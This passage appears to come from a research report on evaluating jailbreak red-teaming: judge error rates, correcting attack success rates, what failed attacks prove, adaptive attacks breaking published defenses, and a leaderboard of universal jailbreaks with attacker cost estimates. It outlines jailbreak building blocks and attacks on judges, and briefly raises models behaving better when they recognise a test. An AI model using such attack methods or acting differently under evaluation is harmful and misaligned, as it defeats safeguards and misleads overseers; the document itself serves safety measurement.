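A false-positive rate of 0.1% hardly affects a single-attempt ASR. ASR at N, however, counts a request as broken if the judge flags any of N responses. If all N are harmless and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

where f is the false-positive rate. With f at 0.1%, this is 63% for 1,000 responses.

| False-positive rate | 1 response | 10 responses | 100 responses | 1,000 responses |
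|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2.3% (FAR.AI's evaluator) | 2.3% | 21% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 16% (HarmBench classifier in Gao's test) | 16% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of at least one false success below 5% over 1,000 attempts, a judge would need a false-positive rate of about one in 20,000. Confirming a rate that low would take roughly 60,000 harmless responses without an error. Even if FAR.AI's evaluator had made no errors on its 354 harmless responses, the audit would have shown only that the evaluator's false-positive rate was probably below about 0.8%.

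A judge's errors are not independent in practice, because it may repeatedly misread refusals of one request and never those of another. The table uses the same false-positive rate for every request. For a given average rate, this gives the highest share of unbroken requests that appear broken, so the table shows the worst case.

In Biroli's results, only 14% of the answers that Granite Guardian flagged were harmful. All 400 requests were broken within 10,000 attempts according to Granite Guardian, 395 according to HarmBench's classifier, and 361 if both had to flag the same answer. Most requests produced so many flags that some were probably right. On the 20 hardest requests, however, only 2 of 97 sampled answers that Granite Guardian alone had flagged were harmful. The false successes were therefore concentrated on the requests that matter most for forecasting ASR at larger N.

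*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes a similar pattern in programming, where models kept writing solutions until one passed a set of tests. The models soon solved the easy problems. On the harder ones that remained, a passing program was more likely to contain a bug the tests missed.

Repeated sampling doesn't always make an attack success rate less reliable. When Beyer and colleagues corrected their results for false positives, the rates from repeated sampling often fell less than single-attempt rates. Most of the successful requests had several harmful answers, so one wrong verdict rarely changed the result. False positives distort the rate most when a single flagged answer decides whether a request counts as a success.

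### Correcting a measured rate

Gao recommends multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, as do Schwinn and colleagues. In Gao's test, this lowers the HarmBench classifier's estimate from 53% to 44%, close to the 45% that people found. But Gao acknowledges that the method doesn't fix low recall, because it can't restore harmful responses that the judge missed. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the estimate falls from 8.4% to 7.9%, even further from 45%.

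Precision also changes with the share of responses that are harmful. FAR.AI's evaluator had similar false-positive rates on Grok 4.3 (3.0%) and GPT-5.5 (2.0%). On Grok, 124 of the 126 responses it judged harmful were harmful. On GPT-5.5, it judged only two responses harmful, and both verdicts were wrong because none of the sampled responses were harmful. Precision measured on a weakly defended model therefore can't be used to correct the ASR of a strongly defended one.

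A more complete correction uses recall and the false-positive rate. If θ is the true share of harmful responses, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, the judge will on average report

observed rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

The first term is the harmful responses that the judge catches and the second is the harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate − f) / (r − f)

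*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). FAR.AI's evaluator has a recall of 76.4% and a false-positive rate of 2.3%, so the formula corrects an observed ASR of 30% to 27.7 / 74.1, or about 37%. Multiplying the observed ASR by the evaluator's precision in the audit, 96%, would instead lower the estimate to 29%.

The corrected figure is also uncertain because the audit only estimates the judge's error rates. Across FAR.AI's 95% intervals for both error rates, the 37% could be anywhere from 33% to 42%, and that range doesn't include the uncertainty in the 30%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to narrow it by choosing which responses to label.

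*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula assumes recall is higher than the false-positive rate. If the two are close, the correction becomes unstable. For Qwen2.5-3B in Gao's test, they differ by only 5.3 points, so a one-point change in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by about 19 points. The formula also can't help when the observed rate is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns that a judge with low recall may report no failures because it misses them, and that only human labels can reveal how many there are.

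A judge's error rates on one model can be reused for another only if they are the same for both (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of how badly reusing error rates can fail. On its human-labeled responses, a group of automated judges wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses and missed 16.4% of the hazardous ones. With those error rates, the judges should flag at least 37.9% of any large set, even one with no hazardous responses. Yet the benchmark reports only 18.65% of responses to attacks as unsafe. Correcting that figure with the formula gives an impossible −42%, so the error rates from the labeled responses can't have applied to the benchmark as a whole.

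### Why the formula fails for ASR at N and coverage

The judge's error rates in the formula must be for the same unit as the observed rate. ASR at N counts requests, so correcting it requires the judge's error rates for requests, which differ greatly from its error rates for single responses.

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each request with FAR.AI's evaluator, and 92% of the requests appear broken. Putting the evaluator's error rates for single responses into the formula gives a corrected ASR of 121%, which is impossible. If errors are independent, 90% of the unbroken requests will have at least one false flag. A request with exactly one harmful response among its 100 will appear broken about 98% of the time, because the evaluator will either catch that response or wrongly flag another. With these whole-request rates, the formula gives a corrected ASR of about 25%. This estimate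 is nearly useless, because a one-point change in the observed rate would move it by about 13 points.

Recall for a request also depends on how many of its responses are harmful. A judge that catches 76% of harmful responses misses a lone harmful response 24% of the time, but if its errors are independent, it misses all five harmful responses to a request only about 0.1% of the time. Correcting accurately for the judge's errors therefore requires knowing how successes are distributed across requests, which is what the tester was trying to measure. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including how it selects and combines responses, instead of checking the judge only on single responses.

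Union coverage has the same problem, with variants in place of attempts. Technique coverage is even easier to inflate, because one false flag on any request credits a technique. Suppose a tester tries each of 34 techniques 100 times on a model that resists them all. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would credit about three techniques on average, and one with a rate of 2.3% would credit about 31. AutoPI's results on AgentDojo don't have this problem, because a program decided which attacks had succeeded.

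For universal jailbreaks, the evaluator's misses are a bigger problem than its false positives. A few false positives can't lift a useless variant to FAR.AI's 75% threshold, but a variant would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% at the evaluator's average error rates. In biology, where the evaluator missed a third of the harmful responses, even a perfect variant would score about 67% on average and fail. Recall must be higher for some attacks, because FAR.AI found universal biology jailbreaks for an older Grok model. But FAR.AI's counts are probably too low, and it acknowledges that there may be more jailbreaks than it reported.

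### More verdicts from more judges

Asking the same judge again, as in the "all of k" rule of Monteuuis and colleagues, can remove random errors. But repetition can't remove an error that the judge makes every time, and a majority vote can even pass more wrong answers than a single check. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of passing a check, and the other 40% have a 5% chance. One check passes 47% of the wrong answers. A majority vote over many checks passes 60%, because the answers with a 75% chance of passing one check almost always win the vote.

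Different judges often make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on responses that all the others had misjudged. If the judges' errors were independent, the two figures would be about the same.

Requiring two classifiers to agree also discards attacks that succeeded. In Biroli's test, 88% of the answers that both classifiers flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of all the answers that HarmBench's classifier flagged. But the answers that both flagged included only about 15% of the harmful answers flagged by at least one classifier.

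*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* used five commercial models from different companies as judges and required at least four to agree that a response was harmful. Across 6,840 attempts, four of the judges called between 58.3% and 66.5% of the responses harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash called only 20.0% harmful. When Gemini voted no, a response counted as harmful only if the other four all voted yes. This rule removes many doubtful successes, but we can't tell from the votes alone whether Gemini missed harm or the others overcounted it.

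Schwinn and colleagues also offer a set of 41 requests on which judges are more reliable. Using this set raises average accuracy from 57% to 70%, which still leaves an average error rate of 30%. Selecting requests because they are easy to judge can also remove the kinds of harm a tester most needs to measure.

### Several positives per request

Schwinn and colleagues advise testers to keep sampling after the first flag and collect several for each request. If each flag has the same independent chance of being right, the chance that at least one of m flags is right is

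1 − (1 − precision)ᵐ

At Granite Guardian's 14% precision, a tester would need 20 flags to be 95% sure that at least one was a real success. At the 2% precision found on the hardest requests, 20 flags would give only a 33% chance.

This also complicates Schwinn and colleagues' most striking result. When they tested attacks on the small model Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before they multiplied ASR by precision and the lowest afterwards. That correction is fair if each broken request has one flagged response, but if Best-of-N produced several for each request, it lowered the ASR too much. The result shows that judge errors can reverse a ranking, but not that Best-of-N is the weakest attack.

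A tester could also require a minimum number of flags before counting an attack on a request as successful. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 1,000 harmless responses produce one false flag on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of five or more is about 0.4%, so requiring five flags would remove nearly all false successes. It would also miss any request on which the attack succeeded only once or twice in 1,000 attempts.

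### Attacking the judge

Gao recommends testing the judge with at least one attack that leaves the harmful content unchanged and reporting how often the verdict changes. This test takes little effort and would have exposed the chat models' vulnerability to polite refusals. A judge that resists simple changes can still fail against a stronger attack. When Gao used GCG to search for a string to append to harmful responses, HarmBench's classifier changed its verdict on 21 of 30 that it had confidently classified as harmful. GCG needs access to the judge's weights, which are public in this case.

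An attack can also exploit a judge's errors without being designed to. One of the attacks that Schwinn and colleagues tested uses a judge's scores to improve its prompts, so it may favor prompts whose responses the judge wrongly scores as harmful. Across the attacks they tested, human ratings of harm didn't consistently rise as the search progressed. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using one judge to guide the search and another to score the final responses, but this helps only if the two judges have different weaknesses.

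### Human checks

The most direct remedy for false positives is to have a person read the evidence for each claimed path. The reader can stop at the first confirmed example, since one is enough to show that a request is broken. Granite Guardian flagged about 174,000 answers in Biroli's test. At its precision of 14%, a person would need to read about seven flagged answers per request on average to find a harmful one, or fewer than 3,000 for all 400 requests. The hardest requests would take about 50 each, if the attack had broken them at all.

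To measure technique coverage, a person would have to confirm at least one success for each credited technique. Comparing the judge's overall ASR with a human ASR isn't enough. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the two rates can match even if the judge is wrong about individual responses. Ten false positives and ten misses would leave the ASR unchanged but produce the wrong list of attack paths.

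People make mistakes too, as the 18 reversed labels in FAR.AI's audit show. Two readers who don't know the judge's verdict or each other's would catch more of these mistakes. To estimate how many harmful responses the judge misses, they also need to read a random sample of the responses it passed. That sample has to be large when harm is rare. If one passed response in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

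## What does it prove when testing finds no working attack?

Finding no harmful responses in a sample, or no successful attacks in a whole test, doesn't prove that none exist. How much such a result rules out depends partly on the size of the test. If each random draw succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent draws all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So after n random trials with no success, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

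Suppose a tester draws 1,000 variants at random, roughly the number in FAR.AI's leaderboard test, and none works. Up to 0.3% of all variants could still work. In a space of 100 million variants, that is up to 300,000. This is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. But random sampling is an impractical way to show that it is zero, because if only one variant worked, the tester would have to try 95 million to have a 95% chance of finding it.

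The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts at one request. After 1,000 failures, each attempt could still have a 0.3% chance of success, and at that rate another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works this out for public test sets such as AdvBench, which has 520 harmful requests. The table shows the chance that a model with a given rate of harmful responses would produce none on AdvBench, and how many prompts a test needs to bring that chance below 5%.

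| True rate of harmful responses | Chance of a clean run on 520 prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A clean run on AdvBench is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 1% and almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000. Kaur uses this point both to defend benchmarks and to criticize them. Suppose a developer thinks a model's rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. A clean run on 520 prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to 44%.

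Kaur also calculates that, in the 1% case, a clean run is evidence 1.4 times as strong as a single harmful response. This makes sense because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful responses in 520, so a run with only one also favors the lower rate. A success that testers can reproduce nearly proves that an attack path exists, while a clean run is very weak evidence that none does, as Kaur agrees.

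### Trials that aren't independent

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, which they rarely are in real tests. Testers often write many variants from a few templates, and variants of one template tend to fail together. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 1,000 variants come from 40 templates and ρ is 0.1, they count as about 294 independent trials, and the ceiling rises from 0.3% to about 1%. The correction is only approximate, but a positive correlation always makes a clean result weaker evidence.

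The ceiling also rises when the judge misses successful attacks. If the judge catches a share r of them, the ceiling becomes 3 / (n × r). With the 76% recall of FAR.AI's evaluator, 1,000 trials with no detected success rule out rates above about 0.4%. With a recall of 30%, the highest that Biroli's classifiers seem to have reached, the same trials rule out only rates above 1%.

In an adaptive attack, an expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each one based on the last answer, has run one trial, not 100. Kaur says that counting prompts as trials is the most likely way to misuse these formulas in the tester's favor. An independent trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. With so few trials, the exact ceiling on the success rate after n failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, so after five failed campaigns, a sixth could still have up to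 a 45% chance of success.

A failed campaign can still be good evidence of safety if such campaigns usually break unsafe models and rarely break safe ones. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If it instead breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failure lowers those odds by only a third. A high attack success rate alone can't distinguish these two kinds of campaign. To find out how often a campaign breaks unsafe models, testers have to run it on a model they know to be breakable. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

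The starting odds matter too. The UK's AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so suppose a reader is 99% sure that a new model has one. If a campaign with a 90% chance of finding such a jailbreak finds nothing, the reader should still be about 91% sure. If a second, independent campaign with the same chance of success also finds nothing, the reader should be about 50% sure. But two teams with the same training and tools aren't independent, because they are likely to overlook the same ideas. And if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the chance of finding a jailbreak is lower than 90%.

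### Estimating what testers haven't seen

Software testers have the same problem. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Many testers use fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Böhme (2018) argues in *STADS* that testers can at least estimate how much of a program's behavior they haven't seen yet, using the methods ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

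Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the most important of these methods while breaking German naval codes, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. The Good-Turing estimate is

Chance that the next draw is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of draws)

Suppose testers sort 200 successful attacks by technique, with one technique per attack, and 12 of the techniques appear exactly once. The chance that the next successful attack uses a new technique is then about 12/200, or 6%. If the testers shuffle the 200 attacks, there is a 6% chance that the last one is among those 12 and so uses a technique that none of the other 199 used. The chance for attack number 201 should be nearly the same.

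When no attack has worked, there are no successes to sort, so Böhme sorts all the inputs into kinds by the path each takes through the program. An input that causes a crash would belong to a new kind, so the chance of finding a crash is at most the chance of finding a new kind. In one example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image-processing library for a week without a crash. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance of finding a new kind was about seven in a million. After 24 hours it had tried 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate was below one in a million.

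If AFL's inputs had been independent random draws, the rule of three would have given a much lower ceiling on the chance of a crash, about 0.05 in a million after 12 hours. The Good-Turing estimate is useful instead for showing whether a search is still reaching new behavior. If a tester's last few hundred prompts kept producing new kinds of response, there is more to explore, even if every attack so far has failed.

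A related formula estimates how many kinds remain unseen. It squares the number of kinds seen once and divides by twice the number seen exactly twice. With 12 techniques seen once and six seen twice, the estimate is at least 12 more. In the AFL example, the estimated total was about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392, so the second estimate was already too low. Böhme found that the estimates generally improved as the number of inputs grew.

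The Good-Turing estimate has weaknesses of its own, even with random draws. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz on how far the estimate can be from the truth (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it for a different purpose). With N draws, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

with probability 1 − γ. For 200 draws and 95% confidence this is 36 points, so the 6% could in principle be as high as 42%. The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution, and the typical error is much smaller. But a guarantee to within one point would take more than 250,000 draws.

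The estimate also depends on how finely the testers divide attacks into kinds. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) apply the method to gaps in training data in *Blind-Spot Mass*, and point out that merging kinds can only make those gaps look smaller. If the testers sorted their 200 attacks into the six broad classes of a technique list, every class might contain either several attacks or none, and the estimate would then be zero because no class had exactly one. With 132 narrow categories, it might be well above 6%.

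Attacks that combine several techniques can cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an invented program in which one run enters a long unexplored section and adds about 1,000 new elements at once. The usual estimate of the chance of finding something new, which counts elements seen only once, then jumps from 4% to an impossible 1,021%. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain such elements, and get 3%. Likewise, if five complex attacks contain all 12 techniques that appear only once, the chance that the next attack contains anything new is nearer 2.5% than 6%.

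### Attackers who adapt or come from somewhere else

Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and build on them, so the chance of hitting a particular bug can rise as the search goes on. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for random inputs substantially underestimate the remaining risk in such searches. To get the risk below a certain level, a tester might have to search orders of magnitude longer than those estimators suggest. The paper proposes corrected estimators for fuzzing, but a jailbreak attacker can change strategy in more ways than a fuzzer can. For example, PAIR's early failures are weak evidence of how its later prompts will do.

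The estimate also applies only to the generator that produced the test inputs. Böhme notes that the statistical claims hold only for inputs that AFL could generate from its starting files. Suppose a generator writes only English role-play prompts, and after 10,000 of them every kind seen has appeared at least twice. The estimate for that generator is zero, but it doesn't cover someone who encodes the request or writes it in another language.

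Kaur's general version of this problem is that, without an assumption linking the test prompts to the prompts a model receives in use, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. All the harm could come from a kind of prompt that the test almost never samples and attackers use constantly. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another over three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle this.

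### Covering 96% of the cells

A tester might instead divide all possible attacks into categories and try to cover nearly every category. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) proves what this can and can't guarantee. Process reward models score the steps in another model's reasoning, and the attacks in the paper make wrong answers score higher. But the theorems apply to anything whose harm can be measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

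They divide the attacks into cells and give each cell the severity of its worst attack. A covered cell is one where the severity is guaranteed to be no more than some small number ε. If ρ is the share of cells covered and U is the highest severity possible in the rest, then

average severity over all cells ≤ ρ × ε + (1 − ρ) × U

and at most a share 1 − ρ of the cells can have a severity above ε. With 100 cells, 96 of them covered and ε equal to zero, the average is at most 0.04 and at most four cells are dangerous. But one of those four could have a severity of 1. Shihab and Afrin prove that no formula based on the covered share alone can promise anything better for the worst cell.

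They illustrate this with an artificial grid of 576 cells of known severity, where a few areas were severe and most were harmless. They ran a search over the grid and set the severity of every cell it visited to almost zero. The last column shows what the worst case would have been if it had fallen in proportion to coverage.

| Cells covered | Worst severity left | Worst severity if proportional |
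|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 55% | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 82% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 96% | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Raising coverage from 55% to 82% did not change the worst case, because the most severe uncovered cell stayed uncovered. At 96% coverage, the worst case was about 11 times as high as a proportional rule would give.

Real tests prove less than tests on this grid, where visiting a cell was enough to make it safe. If one role-play prompt fails, others may still work. Trying a few variants of every technique on a list visits all the cells but doesn't cover any of them in Shihab and Afrin's sense.

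### When nearby attacks do similar harm

A bound on the worst case requires two more facts about the space of attacks. Every possible attack must lie within some distance r of an attack that the testers tried, and harm must change by at most L for each unit of distance. If no tested attack does more harm than ε, then

worst harm ≤ ε + L × r

Under these conditions, any untested attack has a tested neighbor at most r away. The neighbor's harm is at most ε, and the harm of the two attacks differs by at most L × r, so the untested attack's harm is at most ε + L × r. If ε is 0.02, L is 0.5 and r is 0.1, no attack can do more than 0.07 harm. If r is 2, the limit is 1.02, which is useless because harm can't exceed 1 anyway.

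More tests lower this bound only if they reduce the largest gap. Shihab and Afrin tried the formula on a real reward model, using 25 cells that each combined one of five kinds of edit with one of five strengths. They used a rough measured value for L and assumed ε was 0.02. The bound was 0.48 whether they included five cells or 20, and it fell to 0.02 only when they included all 25. They don't present 0.02 as a guarantee. Their L was the largest change they observed, so the true value may be higher, and their distance measure ignored differences in wording within a cell.

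Natural language meets these conditions in a trivial sense. A model accepts prompts of limited length from a limited vocabulary, so r and L must be finite, but they may be far too large to help. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attacker may add any 20 tokens to a request. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible additions. Each differs by one token from about two million others, so a tester would need at least 5 × 10⁹³ tests to come within one token of every addition. Most of these additions are gibberish, but a tester can't skip them for that reason, because the strings that GCG finds often look like gibberish too.

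Harm also does not change gradually. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) remark in *The Attacker Moves Second* that small changes in wording can cause large, unpredictable shifts in a model's behavior, and Angell and colleagues measured shifts of several orders of magnitude. If a model refuses one prompt and fully complies with another that differs by a single token, L is at least 1 per token. The bound is then below 1 only if r is zero, which means testing every prompt.

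Measuring distance by meaning instead of by tokens would bring rewordings of one request close together and make r much smaller, but it wouldn't necessarily help with L. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which recasting the same data leak raised its success rate against GPT-4o from 0% to as much as 100%. Testers would need a measure that puts prompts close together only when the model responds to them similarly. Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that working prompt injections lie in regions, one for each technique on their list, but they describe defining and representing those regions as an open problem.

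The conditions are easy to meet for a short closed list. If an attacker can only choose among 36 fixed prompts, a tester can try all of them, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from the judge's mistakes and the randomness of the model's answers. A tester can't try every possible input to an open text box.

### Twelve defenses with good test results

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed that tests finding few or no working attacks can be badly misleading. They attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defenses used special instructions to the model, extra training, filters, or checks that relied on information hidden from the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defense and succeeded more than 90% of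 the time against most of the 12.

The low attack success rates in the original papers could all have been correct for the attacks those papers used. One defense let through 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but 96% of adaptive attacks in the same setting. Testing it on more fixed attacks of the same kind would only have made the 2% figure more precise.

Automated searches missed working attacks too. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of defenses and scenarios, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in every case. So when an automated search finds no working attack, a large group of people may still find one.

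The conditions favored the attackers. Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit computing power, picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each defense, and in some tests gave the attacker a filter's confidence scores. An outsider attacking a commercial product would usually have less to work with. The researchers accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. Their results show that those defenses had attack paths that the earlier tests missed, but don't measure how often ordinary attackers would find them. The defenses date from 2025 or earlier, so the 90% isn't a forecast for newer ones. But Damianakis and Psounis cite another study in which adaptive attackers with full access to the models succeeded more than half the time against all eight agent defenses tested.

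Nasr and colleagues conclude that an empirical test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They add that the tester should have tried as hard as possible to break it.

### What a clean result supports

A clean result supports a claim about one version of a model, one way of producing attacks, a stated number of attempts and one judge. How strong the claim is depends on the kind of test:

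| Test in which nothing worked | Claim it supports, with 95% confidence where there is a number |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent random variants from one generator | Fewer than 0.3% of that generator's variants work |
| Every prompt on a closed list, tried 100 times each | Any given prompt on the list works less than 3% of the time |
| Five independent expert campaigns | Another campaign of the same kind has less than a 45% chance of success |
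| Attacks that worked before a fix, repeated after it | The fix stops most uses of those prompts as written |

Each figure assumes that the judge catches every successful attack. Testers can make the third claim much stronger by also reporting how often the same kind of campaign breaks a model with a known weakness.

The claim also has to include what the testers were looking for. Red teaming before Fable 5's launch, for instance, was evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but not that the model had no narrow attack paths like the one Amazon's researchers reported.

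Clean results are often most useful in comparisons. If a team repeatedly breaks one model but never breaks another with the same tools and time, the second is probably harder for similar teams to break, though it may still have an attack path. A developer can also rerun the same attacks after every update. If an attack that used to fail now succeeds, and a person confirms the success, that is a reliable sign that something has got worse.

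## How much effort does it take to find a working attack?

Testing can't show that a model has no attack paths, but it can measure how much work it takes to find one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), universal jailbreaks probably exist for every model, so the company aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding one. Testers have measured that effort in dollars, working hours, computing time and attempts.

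Most of these measurements concern universal jailbreaks, because an attacker who has one doesn't need to start again for each request. OpenAI considers this especially important for cyberattacks, which can take an AI agent hundreds of steps. Suppose an attacker needs a new jailbreak at each of 50 steps and finds one 90% of the time. Unless the attacker can retry failed steps, the chance of getting through all 50 is about 0.5%.

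### FAR.AI's leaderboard

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI tested four companies' leading models in June and July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI made its attacks from 67 building blocks. It adapted most of these from papers, code repositories and online forums, rewriting them because developers tend to block prompts that have already circulated widely.

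Of the 67, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, for example inside a document that the model has to complete. Another 21 add something around the request, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. Seventeen transform the content, for instance by encoding it or turning it into an image, and six send a fixed follow-up message after the first answer. A variant has one core strategy, any number of additions, at most one transformation and sometimes a follow-up, which allows more than 100 million combinations.

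FAR.AI drew 1,000 of these variants at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Each set covered the core strategies about evenly. The red-teamer used experience of what usually works to choose the other building blocks, but didn't adapt them to a particular model.

The test set had 360 requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half stated a harmful purpose, and the other half gave no purpose but asked for technical details with little legitimate use. Outside experts reviewed the technical requests and sometimes disagreed about those on chemistry and explosives, where legitimate uses are more common.

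Trying all 1,500 variants on all 360 requests would take 540,000 attempts per model. FAR.AI reduced this number by testing in three stages and dropping a variant from a domain as soon as it failed a stage.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

The first stage takes only 60,000 attempts per model and loses few good variants. A variant that works on 80% of requests has a 99% chance of passing, compared with about 0.5% for one that works on 10%. A variant that passes all three stages in at least one domain counts as a universal jailbreak.

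| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The difference between Grok and Gemini is too large to be luck. Allowing for sampling error, another 1,000 random variants would put Grok's true rate between about 5% and 8%, and Gemini's between about 1% and 3%. FAR.AI also tested the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreaks for them either.

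The expert set was half the size, and its share of working variants was 12 times as high on Grok and 26 times as high on Gemini. FAR.AI describes the expert's gain as roughly tenfold, which does not account for the difference in size. FAR.AI argues that the expert improved attacks on the same weak points instead of finding new ones, because both sets had their highest success rates in the same domains. That is plausible, but two sets of attacks could succeed most often in the same domains and still exploit different weaknesses within them.

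Neither set produced a universal jailbreak in biology, even for Grok and Gemini. Filters in front of the models may be part of the reason. When FAR.AI sent requests without a jailbreak, all four services blocked at least 80% of the biology requests before the model began to answer. Gemini's service blocked none of the cyber, explosives or radiological and nuclear requests at that stage. But these filters can't explain every case where no universal jailbreak was found, because OpenAI's service blocked almost none of the chemistry requests before the model began to answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol still had no universal jailbreak in chemistry.

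### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the results. It requires that no known or easily found version of these attacks can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't meet it. FAR.AI says developers can meet the standard with defenses that their competitors have already deployed and publicly described, such as input and output filters and monitors that read a model's reasoning or internal activations.

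A model that fails the standard lacks protection that other companies already provide, but passing doesn't mean it has no attack paths, since some may lie outside the test. The test includes no harmless requests, so a service that refused everything would pass. Claude Fable 5's service blocked all the plain harmful requests before the model answered, which is reassuring only if it doesn't also block many legitimate questions about biology or security.

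### The average price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's best-known figures are $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each is the amount FAR.AI spent on random search against the model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. This implies that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reports an average cost of $58 for a Grok jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. The jailbreaks from random search tended to be universal in only one domain, and none was universal in biology. These results contradict FAR.AI's statement that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok in every domain tested.

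Most attackers need only one jailbreak, not 63, and would probably stop searching once they had it, so an average doesn't describe what they would do either. They would also have to check that it was reliable. FAR.AI therefore built a second measure, which estimates what a careful attacker would pay to find and confirm a single universal jailbreak.

### The cost to a careful attacker

The modeled attacker takes variants from the pool in random order. It screens each one on eight requests and runs a longer test on those that succeed on at least half. It stops at the first variant that passes the longer test. Four factors determine how much effort this takes.

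*Price per attempt.* This is the average cost of one query, based on the number of tokens and the developer's prices. Call it c.

The longer test has 103 attempts, including the eight from the screen. FAR.AI chose this number so that a test could distinguish a variant that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. If a share s of variants passes the screen, an attacker makes 8 + 95s attempts per variant on average. When s is 10%, the average is 17.5, compared with 103 for an attacker who skips the screen.

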